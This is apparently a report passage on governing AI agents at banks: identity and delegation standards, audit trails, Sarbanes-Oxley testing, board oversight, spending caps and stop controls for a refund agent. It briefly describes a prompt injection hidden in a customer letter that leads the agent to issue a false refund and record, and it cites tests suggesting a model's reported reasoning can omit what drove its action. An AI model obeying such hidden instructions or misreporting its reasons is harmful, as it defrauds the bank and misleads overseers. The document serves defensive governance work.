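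MAS plans a protocol called "Know Your Agent" for verifying customers' agents. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced the work on 19 November 2026 (Tan, 2026, *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance*). The protocol should let a bank establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to allow. Chia said that many financial institutions have not yet set terms or channels for such agents. Some customers have given agents their login details, so the bank cannot tell whether the customer or the agent is acting.

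*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending the OAuth family of standards so that an agent could present three linked credentials, one each for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. A bank could then check that a real customer had authorised this agent for this purpose, even if the bank had never dealt with the agent's maker.

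Alan Chan and colleagues argue in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each instance of a system should have its own identifier, just as each Boeing 747 has its own registration as well as a model number. If the bank runs fifty copies of the refund agent and one receives corrupted instructions, a log that records only "refund agent" won't show which copy it was. They also want identifiers to link to information such as whom to contact to shut a system down. These proposals depend on many companies adopting them.

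### How many organisations can do this now

There is little good evidence on how often organisations can trace what their agents do. The figure people quote comes from a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which found that 68% of organisations can't reliably distinguish agent activity from human activity in their own systems. *Who Owns the Agent When It Acts on Your Data?* (Garg, 2026) quotes it without naming a sponsor. Sponsorship matters here because security companies pay for many of the Alliance's surveys, and those that sell identity software benefit from an alarming result. Garg works for Deloitte, which sells advice on the same problem.

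Even if the number is accurate, it doesn't measure traceability to a person. An organisation in the other 32% may know that an agent made a change but not know who authorised the agent. The survey also measured what people believe about their systems, and those beliefs may be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

A bank could test whether its agents' actions can be traced to a person in an afternoon. Staff could draw 100 record changes at random and try to establish, from the logs alone, whether a person or an agent made each one and, if it was an agent, which one and under whose authority. If a regulator asked several banks to do this and publish the results, the evidence would be more useful than another opinion survey.

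### Where the trail breaks

Many older systems can't read a two-name token. Suppose the bank's payment system dates from the 1990s and accepts instructions only from a single shared account called "refunds". Both names are lost at the connection between the new software and the old, so the payment log will show only that "refunds" paid £120. The bank can partly fix this by recording the names and a case number at the connection, so that staff can later match that record to the payment log. But if the agent and a clerk both use the account directly, the bank can't tell their payments apart.

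Names also get lost in long chains of agents. Garg points out that orchestrating agents pass tasks to sub-agents, and that most audit logs were not built to preserve the link to the original human decision. If each handover kept the names 95% of the time, a refund that went through five handovers would keep them throughout only about 77% of the time, leaving some 450 of the day's 2,000 refunds without a complete trail. In practice the failures probably wouldn't be random. One badly configured sub-agent might drop the names every time, which is easier to find and fix.

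Under RFC 8693, the customer database should consider only the manager and the records agent when it decides whether to accept the correction. The standard treats the name of the refund agent, which came earlier in the chain, as background information. An investigator can still read that name, but it wouldn't have led the database to reject the correction.

A complete trail can still be misleading. Suppose the customer attaches a letter to her complaint and uses white text on a white background to hide an instruction for the agent to refund £480 and record that the bank was at fault. This is called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, every token is valid, every fingerprint matches, and the log shows a refund under the manager's authority, but not that the customer caused it. The investigator can trace it to her only if the bank also kept the letter. The token still limits the damage because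 it covers only her account, so the hidden instruction can't use it to reach anyone else's.

A tamper-evident log also can't show that an entry was never written. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that work done through emergency accounts, which administrators use when normal logins fail, can't be directly attributed to individuals and may not be logged. The best way to check for missing entries is to compare the log with an independent count. If the payment system sent 2,003 refunds yesterday and the agent log contains 2,000, the bank needs to account for the other three.

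Garg recommends that organisations log an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The logged reasoning could give an investigator somewhere to start, but AISI's cheating tests suggest that a model's account of its reasons may leave out what produced the action.

### When the trace is complete and the fault is somewhere else

Even a perfect trace shows only who authorised what. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant writing for Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate how serious its manufacturing problems were. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results, it noticed that the tool always rated one site's problems medium or low. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words like "sterile" and, when it didn't find them,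 gave lower ratings to some problems that it should have rated high.

The company could presumably trace each of those ratings to a member of the quality team. The more serious mistake was to use the tool at a site whose data was new to the tool, and the reviewers could not easily notice this because they saw one rating at a time. The company has since required a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. This also creates a record of the decision to use the tool there, which the log of individual ratings does not contain.

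A bank should therefore record changes to the agent as carefully as it records the changes the agent makes. Under the draft PIC/S annex on AI, medicines factories should likewise document any change to a model or its surroundings and decide whether to test the model again. If the refund agent's log includes the model version beside each action, an investigator can see that the false records began an hour after the vendor's update in March. The token on each false record names the refunds manager, who had authorised an agent that worked properly in February. Whether she was at fault depends on what the vendor told her about the update and what she did with that information.

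## What auditors need before they rely on an agent's work

An external auditor has to judge whether the bank's accounts are right and, under US law, whether its controls would have caught a serious error, but not whether the refunds manager was at fault for the false records. An auditor who doubts the agent can insist on more expensive tests, and in a serious case the bank must tell investors that its controls are inadequate, so it will usually be cheaper to put someone in charge of the agent.

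### From an executive's signature to a refund

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act applies to companies, including foreign ones, that sell shares or bonds to the American public, so it would apply to the bank with the refund agent if the bank's shares were listed in New York.

The company's chief executive and chief finance officer must each sign a certificate with the annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the accounts give a fair picture, that they are responsible for the company's controls, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about any serious deficiencies. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Act therefore already makes two named people accountable, but neither is likely to know about the refund agent.

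Management must then assess whether the controls that protect the accounts were effective at the end of the year. At larger companies, the external auditor tests those controls and gives a separate opinion. The Act directed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, to write the standard for this work. Auditors must follow the current version, *AS 2201*.

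A flaw in a company's controls is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that it would let through an error big enough to matter to investors. If there is even one material weakness, management and the auditor must both report that the controls are ineffective, even if nobody has found a mistake in the accounts.

At a big bank, the refund agent probably couldn't cause a material weakness by itself. If the average refund is £100 and 1% are wrong, the errors come to about £730,000 a year. Auditors often treat about 5% of profit as material, which would be £100 million for a bank that earns £2 billion. At a small lender that earns £20 million, one day of refunds at the £500 limit would reach that 5%. Auditors also have to consider deficiencies in combination. If a bank's 300 agents all receive updates through the same careless process, the auditor must consider what could go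 wrong in all of them at once.

Accountability through a Sarbanes-Oxley audit covers only what affects the bank's financial statements. A false record can harm a customer without changing the bank's profit, and the auditor has little reason under the Act to look for such records.

### Where the auditor asks for a person

The Act names nobody below the two executives, but the auditor's standard puts pressure on companies to name others. To test a control, the auditor must determine whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do it effectively, so the bank has to be able to say who that person is. Most companies keep a register that lists a "control owner" for each control. Many finance officers also ask these owners to sign statements that their controls worked, as some support for the officers' own certificates.

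If the bank relies on the refunds manager's morning review of unusual refunds, the auditor will ask what counts as unusual, look at old lists with her notes on them, and find out what she did about the bad refunds. If she needs a committee's permission to stop the agent, the auditor may doubt that she has enough authority. No regulator has ordered the bank to name her, but the bank can't use her review as evidence without naming her.

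A control owner isn't necessarily an agent owner. The refunds manager might own the morning review and an IT manager might own the procedure for approving updates, while nobody owns the agent as a whole. An auditor could accept this if the two controls together covered the risk.

### Why the agent shouldn't approve its own refunds

Businesses usually have one person request a payment, another approve it and a third record it. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and someone other than the person who made an honest mistake has a chance to catch it. Guidance from the North Carolina State Treasurer cites the failure of dual authorisation for significant payments as an example of a deficiency that may be a material weakness.

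The refund agent approves, pays and records each refund, so its record will match the payment even when the decision was wrong. The agent doesn't gain from theft, but a customer who tricks it with a hidden instruction can get it to approve, pay and record an improper refund.

The bank could have a second agent approve the refunds. If that agent caught 90% of the 20 daily errors, only two would get through. But if both agents run on the same model and misread the account in the same way in 16 of the 20 cases, at least 16 errors will get through. A clerk, or a simple rule in the payment system, is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first agent.

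The people who manage the agent need separate duties too. COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing bodies, recommends in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its outputs. If the refunds manager could do both, she could rewrite the agent's instructions so that awkward cases never reached her list. COSO also recommends that an AI tool's owner have the authority to change it, which seems to conflict with this separation. The bank can follow both recommendations if the owner may stop the agent and order changes, while someone else makes them and another person reviews the results.

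### Why one test isn't enough

Automation usually saves auditors work. Suppose a bank's payment system rejects any refund above £500. The auditor can read the rule, submit a refund of £501 and watch it fail. As long as the bank has good controls over changes to its software, that one test shows how the system will treat every refund above the limit. Under AS 2201, the auditor can rely on the result in later years without repeating the test, after confirming that nobody has changed the program.

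The agent's judgment about whether a customer owes a charge is different because it doesn't follow a rule written in code. The agent may get one dispute right and a similar one wrong because the customer worded it differently, or answer the same dispute differently on different days. The vendor may also replace the model. COSO therefore advises companies to treat the output of generative AI as a claim that needs checking. Speakers at a December 2025 conference of the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body, called for controls designed for probabilistic systems, according to Riveron's *Q4 2025 Accounting Advisory Guide*.

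The bank can make the auditor's job easier by leaving less to the agent. Ordinary software can enforce the £500 limit, check that the disputed charge exists, and block a second refund of the same charge. The auditor can test these controls in the usual way, and needs a new kind of evidence only for the decisions the agent still makes.

### A sample of 25 refunds

When people perform a control many times a day, audit firms often test about 25 examples of it. Suppose 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, about 20 a day, and the auditor picks 25 at random. Each one has a 99% chance of being right, so the chance that all 25 are right is

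0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

The auditor would therefore find no errors about 78% of the time. After a clean sample, the auditor could be 90% confident only that fewer than about 9% of refunds, or about 176 a day, are wrong. That assurance may be enough for a clerk's review that backs up several other controls, but it's poor evidence about an agent that nobody else checks.

If an agent makes an error in one refund out of 100, an auditor would need to check 299 refunds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At three minutes each, that would take about 15 hours, which a bank could easily manage. For a serious mistake that happens once in 10,000 refunds, the auditor would need to check about 30,000, which would take 1,500 hours.

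Choosing a better sample often takes less work than checking a bigger one. If all 20 errors are among the day's 200 record changes, an auditor who checks 25 of them at random would find at least one error about 93% of the time.

The date of each refund also matters. According to an older version of the PCAOB standard, the auditor's opinion is about whether controls were effective at the end of the company's year. If the vendor replaced the model on 1 December, a sample spread evenly over the year would mostly test a model that the bank no longer uses. The new model will have handled 62,000 refunds by 31 December, which is enough for the auditor to sample.

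### What could replace the sample

COSO lists five approaches that companies can combine: human review, performance tests, comparison with other models, continuous monitoring, and validation by an outside party.

For a performance test, the bank could collect 1,000 past disputes whose right answers it already knows, and run each new version of the agent on them before using it. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time would get about ten wrong, and would have about a one in 23,000 chance of getting them all right. The bank should run each dispute more than once, because the agent's answers can vary. If the agent mishandles a particular dispute one time in 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, while 20 runs have a 36% chance. The vendor shouldn't see the disputes beforehand, since it could tune the agent to pass. The bank also needs to add disputes to the test whenever it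 introduces a new kind of charge.

A model from a different developer could re-examine all 2,000 refunds each day. If it disagreed with the agent about 60 of them, clerks could settle those in three hours. The auditor would then have some evidence about every refund instead of good evidence about 25. It is hard to say which is better. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), discusses the same difficulty with AI tools that auditors use themselves. It warns that results for a whole population may be less conclusive about each item than traditional testing, and that there may be no way to compare the two numerically.

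COSO describes an agent that matches entries in a company's accounts. The agent posts a match by itself only if its confidence exceeds a threshold the company has validated and the match breaks no policy. Otherwise it sends the match to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of the results afterwards. The refund agent could work the same way, provided the bank had confirmed that the agent is right more often when it reports higher confidence.

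The amount of evidence the bank needs also depends on how it uses the agent's output. COSO considers a company to be relying on AI when management uses the output as part of its evidence that a control works. The company should then document the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and keep enough evidence for someone else to check. If a clerk reworks a sample of refunds from the original account data and records the result, COSO doesn't count this as reliance, and the company may need less evidence about the model.

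Anita Doutt, an accountant at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called the ability to retrace an algorithm's steps a key safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025). A year later, her colleague Michal Dusza asked what assurance companies get from suppliers about the AI in their products, as Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*.

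Suppliers may have to provide more of this evidence. The law firm ZwillGen forecasts in *No More “Trust Me, Bro”* (2025) that buyers, insurers and auditors will demand a standard package of test results, change records and monitoring data. The package covers the AI system in detail but doesn't include an owner's name.

### Which audit bodies ask for a named owner

None of the main audit bodies asks companies to name an approver for every agent action, but COSO asks for a named owner of each AI tool. ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and govern IT, asks for the same in a blog post about high-impact AI. The table also includes the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that independent certifiers can assess an organisation against.

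| Document | Status | Does it ask for a named owner? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSO guidance on generative AI | Published 23 February 2026 | Yes, for each AI tool and use case, including agents | Nobody |
| ISACA blog post | Published early 2026 | Yes, for each high-impact AI capability | Nobody |
| PCAOB standard AS 2201 | In force | Not for AI, but the auditor must consider who performs each control | Auditors of US-listed companies |
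| FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI | Published March 2026 | Not for clients' agents, because it covers audit firms' own tools | Nobody |
| IIA Global Internal Audit Standards | In force since January 2025 | No | Internal auditors who belong to the IIA or hold its certificates |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023 | Organisations must allocate AI roles, but not one person per agent | Organisations that seek certification or promise it in a contract |

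COSO's sample entry for a company's list of AI uses names a team, "AP Ops" (accounts payable), as the owner of an invoice tool, so its request is less strict than it looks. A company could copy this example and still have no individual to question. ISACA's author is stricter, and argues that committees don't replace "individual accountability for outcomes".

KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that COSO's generative AI guidance is neither an update to its general framework nor a set of required controls. But companies may find it hard to ignore. They must assess their controls against a recognised framework, and COSO's is the most commonly used, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). The accounting firm EisnerAmper (2026) predicts that external auditors will increasingly refer to the new guidance when evaluating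 AI controls. If EisnerAmper is right, a company without named owners will have to explain to its auditor what it does instead. Uniqus' *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that companies that delay face audit findings and possible material weaknesses, but Uniqus is a consultancy with an interest in hurrying them.

The IIA is one of COSO's five sponsors, and *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026), an article in the IIA's magazine, reported the guidance. Sponsorship and a magazine article do not amount to a rule that internal auditors must insist on an owner for each agent.

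An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing AI, but the auditor would still need to see tests of whether the refund agent decides disputes correctly.

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance discusses certifying each AI tool for a particular use. Hinks (2026) reports in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* that the regulator also warned that people remain accountable for audit quality. In the UK, the partner in charge of an audit already signs the report in their own name. The partner can't have checked everything that a large team and its software did, so their position is much like an executive's under the Senior Managers Regime.

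According to Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026), the PCAOB revised its agenda around the start of October 2026, after its first public consultation on it. The agenda includes research on technology but no standard on AI. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* shows that in November its staff were considering guidance on "super intelligence", apparently its term for AI, in companies' financial reporting and audits. Named owners don't appear in the plan.

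In November 2025, Christina Ho, then a member of the PCAOB's board, said the agency had fallen behind on technology and that audit firms needed clear principles (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). Dozens of letters to the PCAOB the following spring put AI near the top of the list of threats it should address (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

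### The case for leaving the standards alone

Others think the existing standards are adequate. Dusza said in June 2026 that it would be hard to write anything prescriptive while the technology changes so fast, and that COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance for management already help. He thought his office might issue reminders. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, recommended in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) further research on technology, but gave priority to other projects, including fraud and auditor independence.

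There are good reasons for this view. Audit standards mostly describe what a control has to achieve and leave the method to the company, so they still apply when an agent replaces a clerk. An auditor who thinks 25 refunds are too few can already ask for 299, and can reject a vendor's assurance that its agent works.

Supporters can also point out that company reports do not yet show a problem caused by agents. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) found that 238 of 3,307 annual reports for financial years ending up to June 2025 disclosed a material weakness. The five main themes included poor separation of duties but not AI. There is no widely reported case of a company blaming a material weakness on an AI agent.

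That absence is only weak evidence that agents are safe. KPMG's figures stop before agents became common, and companies report lesser deficiencies to their audit committees, not to the public. A company might also attribute an agent's error to poor access controls or a badly managed software change. In KPMG's study, 58% of the companies with material weaknesses reported IT problems. Some companies may not know that AI was involved, because suppliers build it into ordinary accounting software. CAQ (2026) calls this "invisible AI".

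Companies may also fix a fault without asking whether it was a control deficiency. COSO describes an AI process that estimated a company's unbilled expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process stopped recording the monthly expense. Staff noticed at the end of the month and added an alert for such changes. KPMG reminds companies that when they repair an AI system, they should also consider whether the fault was a control deficiency.

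The existing standards are least helpful on classifying an agent. AS 2201 covers controls that people perform, whose competence the auditor can judge, and automated controls that work the same way until somebody changes them. An agent fits neither description. One audit firm might test a model version once, as it would a program, while another might sample the agent's decisions all year, as it would a clerk's. Two banks with the same agent could then face very different demands.

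The PCAOB's staff could deal with this in guidance, without a new standard. They could explain when an auditor may rely on last year's test of an agent and how much testing should follow a change of model. They could also explain whose authority and competence the auditor should assess when an agent performs the control. If it is the person in charge of the agent, companies that want to rely on agents will have to name that person.

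## What boards can require and how internal governance would change

A board can decide at its next meeting, without waiting for the PCAOB or any other regulator, that no agent may make payments or change a regulated record until a named person has agreed to be accountable for that agent. This rule would take staff time and delay projects that executives have promised to deliver, so directors will want to know what they risk without it.

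### What directors risk under Delaware law

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts have set the best-known standard for how directors must oversee a company. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting legal compliance and other central risks to the board. They must then monitor that system and not ignore clear warnings (red flags).

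Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Gross negligence isn't enough. In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a *Caremark* claim against 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. A panel had blown out of a Boeing aircraft in mid-flight because workers had not put back four bolts, and regulators then found 97 alleged breaches of their rules. The board had been receiving reports of manufacturing problems for years.

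*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues) explains why the claim still failed. Two board committees oversaw safety and reported regularly, and the judge thought that repeated reports of a continuing risk might only show that the reporting system was working. "If everything is a red flag, then nothing is," she wrote. Bad faith is still hard to plead even after a widely publicized failure, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

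Yim and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, which the court allowed to proceed. The bank's board took a year and a half to end illegal practices, and the court inferred that the board had delayed on purpose so that the bank could plan how to replace the revenue.

Suppose the bank with the refund agent is a Delaware company, and its board learns from a quarterly report that the agent has written about 1,800 false records. If the directors order a fix and it doesn't work well, their position is much like that of Boeing's board. If they know that the records break the law but let the agent run for another 18 months to keep £3 million in savings, their position is closer to that of Regions Bank's board. Directors who never receive a report could also be at risk, though probably not over one refund agent. Agents would be easier to classify as a central risk if the bank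 used them to approve loans or detect money laundering.

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI leaves the standard unchanged but alters how directors prove good faith. He thinks clearly assigned internal responsibility may become important evidence, along with board minutes and regular reviews. Named owners would therefore help a board defend itself, but a board with good reports could probably satisfy *Caremark* without them.

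Matera also warns directors to look for signs that their monitoring has failed. If refund complaints double while the bank's automatic checks find fewer errors, directors should ask what is wrong with the checks.

Delaware applies the duty of oversight to officers too, within their own areas, so the retail executive would have a duty to oversee refunds. But shareholders would have to prove that she acted in bad faith, whereas the FCA has to prove only that she failed to take reasonable steps. British directors owe their company reasonable care, skill and diligence, which is also a stricter test than Delaware's, though British shareholders seldom sue to enforce it.

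### What investors and insurers add

Proxy advisers recommend how investors should vote at company meetings. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, added a section on AI to its policy for 2025. It expects companies that develop or use AI to disclose clearly how the board oversees it, according to Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*. According to Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), which summarises the policy as of August 2026, Glass Lewis may recommend votes against individual directors if an AI-related incident occurs and there is evidence that poor oversight caused material harm to shareholders.

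That policy would rarely apply to the refund agent, because its errors are too small to hurt a big bank's shareholders. Directors also have little to fear from the vote. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports that directors of S&P 500 companies received 96% support on average.

Shareholders have also put forward proposals about AI, but this route is narrowing. EY counted around 300 shareholder proposals of all kinds that went to a vote at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 43% fewer than in 2024. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) urges Congress to oppose the SEC's rescission of Rule 14a-8, which shareholders use to get their proposals onto a company's ballot. Glass Lewis will replace its single set of recommendations with four in 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025), so companies may find it harder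 to tell what it expects of them.

*US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) reports that 65% of US investors in a 2024 Glass Lewis survey thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI. About half wanted a committee charter or similar document to set out that duty. These answers concern the board's own role and don't show that investors want a named owner for each agent.

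Insurers have a more direct interest in the details, because directors' and officers' insurance pays legal costs and damages when someone sues the people who run a company. Before renewing the bank's policy, an insurer could reasonably ask how many agents can move money, how much each can pay in a day, and who can stop them. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose the important facts it knows or ought to know, including those a reasonable search would reveal. If the bank has never counted its agents, it can't answer reliably, and a wrong answer could let the insurer reduce or refuse a claim. *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026* (Ruiz, 2026) reports that many boards lack the skills and insurance readiness for AI risks, though WTW, the broker that ran the survey, earns money by helping companies arrange such insurance.

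### How many boards have assigned the job

Three organisations have counted how many large American companies say that their boards oversee AI. The accounting firm EY read the filings of Fortune 100 companies for *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025). Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, did the same for the S&P 100. ISS, the other large proxy adviser, looked at the S&P 500, and *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (BCLP, 2026) reports its count.

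| Who counted | Companies | What they disclosed in 2025 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Fortune 100 | About 40% had given AI oversight to at least one board committee | 11% in 2024 |
| Glass Lewis | S&P 100 | 54% had the full board or a committee oversee AI | None given |
| ISS | S&P 500 | More than 20% named AI as a matter for board oversight | 3.2% in 2023 |

These figures are more consistent than they look. According to Wenger, 63% of the companies in Glass Lewis's 54% had assigned AI oversight to a committee, which is about 34% of the S&P 100 and close to EY's 40%. The ISS figure is lower, perhaps because it includes many smaller companies. All three figures count disclosures, so they miss boards that oversee AI without saying so and include any that only added a sentence to their annual filing.

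The figures for 2026 measure boards' attention to AI and their expertise in it, but not how many boards have assigned AI oversight. EY found that 17% of S&P 500 boards had a technology committee, up from 15% in 2022, and that 37% of the companies cited AI experience for at least one director. In Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), a survey of 772 people by a consultancy and a director-recruitment network, about a quarter of boards discussed AI at every meeting. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), a survey of about 600 American directors by the accounting firm, 71% said their boards needed stronger AI skills. Only 27% rated specialised expertise as very important in their next recruit, while 81% said the same of fitting in with the board's culture.

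Boards that assign AI oversight to a committee usually choose the audit committee. An audit committee thinks first about the accounts, which a false customer record may never affect. Niemann found that companies tended to describe AI oversight more fully when another committee, such as technology, was responsible for it. If the bank assigns oversight of agents to its audit committee, the committee's charter should state that this oversight covers customer records.

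### A £500 limit and a £1 million day

The delegation of authority is probably the document that most needs to change. In most organisations it limits the size of each payment, which works for people because they are slow. A clerk who takes three minutes over a refund can issue 160 in an eight-hour day, so a £500 limit on each refund also limits the bank's daily exposure through him to £80,000, without a separate daily limit.

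The agent has the same £500 limit but issues 2,000 refunds a day:

2,000 × £500 = £1,000,000

The agent can therefore commit as much money as 12.5 clerks. A daily cap of £100,000 cuts the bank's maximum exposure to a tenth of that, slightly more than one clerk could commit. A delegation of authority that covers agents needs a limit on each action and a limit on the total over a period. It also needs a separate limit on changes to records, because a spending cap doesn't stop the agent from writing false records.

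The bank needs to know what it normally spends on refunds before it chooses the cap. If refunds average £40, an ordinary day costs £80,000 and the cap leaves some room. If they average £100, an ordinary day costs £200,000 and the agent would reach the cap around noon. Staff would soon get used to overriding it, so a cap of £250,000 would be better, and it would still cut the maximum by three quarters.

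### Who sets the cap and who can stop the agent

If refunds average £40 and the bank adopts the £100,000 cap, a reasonable arrangement would make it easy to reduce the agent's power and harder to increase it.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Let any agent pay more than £250,000 a day | The board |
| Set or raise the refund agent's daily cap, up to £250,000 | The retail executive |
| Lower the cap | The refunds manager, as agent owner, or her deputy |
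| Enter the limits in the payment system | A payments engineer, with a colleague checking the change |
| Stop the agent | Anyone on the refunds team or the night operations desk, without permission |
| Restart the agent | The owner or deputy, together with someone from the risk department |

Under this arrangement, the clerk who noticed two odd refunds in April could have stopped the agent himself. If he had been wrong, a two-hour pause would have delayed about 170 refunds, a minor disruption worth accepting so that staff don't hesitate to stop an agent.

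People aren't always watching, so ordinary software outside the agent should also stop it when:

- it has paid £100,000 in a day or £10,000 in an hour;
- the vendor has changed the model or its instructions and the bank has not tested the new version;
- clerks reject more than 30 of its proposed record changes in a day; or
- the payment system has sent more refunds than the agent's log contains.

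The hourly limit is three times the average hourly spend because refunds cluster in the daytime. If the agent started paying £500 on every claim at six on a Friday evening, it would reach that limit in about a quarter of an hour. With only the daily cap, it would pay out the £40,000 left for Friday in just under an hour. If the cap then reset at midnight, the agent could pay another £100,000 on each of the next three days, a total of £340,000 by Monday morning. The agent should therefore stay off until somebody restarts it.

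A false alarm on Friday evening could leave more than 5,000 customers waiting until Monday, so the owner or deputy, and someone from risk, must be on call at weekends. The limits also won't catch an agent that overpays everyone by £3, since this would add only £6,000 to the day's total. The bank still needs the sample checks that an auditor would expect.

A clerk would approve every change to a customer's record. This would be nearly a full-time job, but the savings from using the agent would easily pay the clerk's salary.

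### What the board sees

The board doesn't need to know about individual refunds. Manchanda and Reid, two advisers at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, suggest in *Mills Review* that every set of board papers should cover what could go wrong with AI, how the board would know, and what management would do about it.

The board's quarterly report on the refund agent could fit in a few lines. It would show the agent's spending cap beside its usual daily spend, how many times a person or system stopped it, and how long after the first sign of trouble each stop came. It would also show how many false records the checks found, how many of those the bank had corrected, and whether the agent was without an owner at any point in the quarter.

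The board should also see the sum of the caps, because no agent owner is responsible for it. If 20 of the bank's 300 agents can move money and each has a daily cap of £100,000, together they could commit £2 million a day. That might be acceptable if the agents ran on different models, but if all 20 depend on the same one, a single bad update could affect them all.

### A register that people keep up to date

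The bank can't add up the caps unless it knows which agents it has. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* recommends starting with an inventory, and reports that many legal departments are surprised by how many agents their organisation is using. Deloitte sells advice on this work, but it is hard to see how else a company could begin.

The refund agent's entry would name the refunds manager as owner, one of her team leaders as deputy, and the retail executive as the accountable senior manager. It would also list the systems the agent can write to, its limits, the vendor and model version, the date of the last test, and how to stop it. The deputy is needed outside the owner's working hours as well as during her holidays. She works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so an agent that runs day and night operates in her absence about three quarters of the time.

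Registers go out of date because nobody faces consequences when they do. The bank can avoid this by issuing login credentials only to agents on the register, and by checking the register against the list of working credentials every month. If 312 agents have working credentials and the register contains 300, somebody has to find owners for the other twelve or switch them off.

Owners also change jobs. If a quarter of them do so each year, 75 of the 300 agents will need a new owner, more than one a week. The personnel department should tell whoever keeps the register as soon as an owner resigns. The deputy would take over on the owner's last day, and the agent would stop if nobody had accepted the role permanently within, say, ten working days. The new owner should receive the latest test results and a list of known faults, and should practise stopping the agent before accepting it. The bank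 should also cancel any authority the agent holds in the old owner's name. Otherwise, the agent's actions will still appear in the logs under the name of someone who has left.

### How other parts of the bank would change

Manchanda and Reid write that nearly all senior managers will have some responsibility for overseeing AI and that their statements of responsibilities must set this out. That requirement is too strong for the refund agent, because a statement that covers refunds already covers the software that issues them. An extra line is useful where an agent works across two departments. Retail banking is responsible for the payment, but the chief operations officer may be responsible for the customer database, and the bank should record which of them is accountable if the agent corrupts the database.

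Banks usually divide control among the business that takes a risk, a risk department that challenges it, and internal auditors who check both. For the refund agent, the refunds team would run and test it. The risk department would set the minimum standard for those tests, challenge the cap and help decide on restarts. It shouldn't design the agent's controls, because it would then be judging its own work. Internal audit could try to stop the agent without warning on a Friday evening and time how long it takes.

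The vendor's contract needs to change as well. The bank should ask for 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its instructions, the right to keep the old version until the new one has passed its tests, and a warning within a day if another customer finds a serious fault. It should also be able to stop the agent without the vendor's help. A vendor may still forget to mention an update or think it too small to matter, so the bank should run some of its test disputes through the live agent every night.

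An incident plan should specify who hears about a problem and how quickly. The clerk who stops the agent would call the duty manager, who would reach the owner or deputy within an hour. The retail executive would hear the same day about any false record that had left the bank, for example in a report to a credit agency. The chair of the board committee would hear within a day if more than 100 customers were affected. If false records amount to a personal data breach that is likely to put customers at risk, the bank must by law tell the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

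### Three ways to divide the responsibility

A board can make one executive responsible for all AI, make the head of each business area responsible for the agents in that area, or give each agent an owner who escalates problems to a senior manager.

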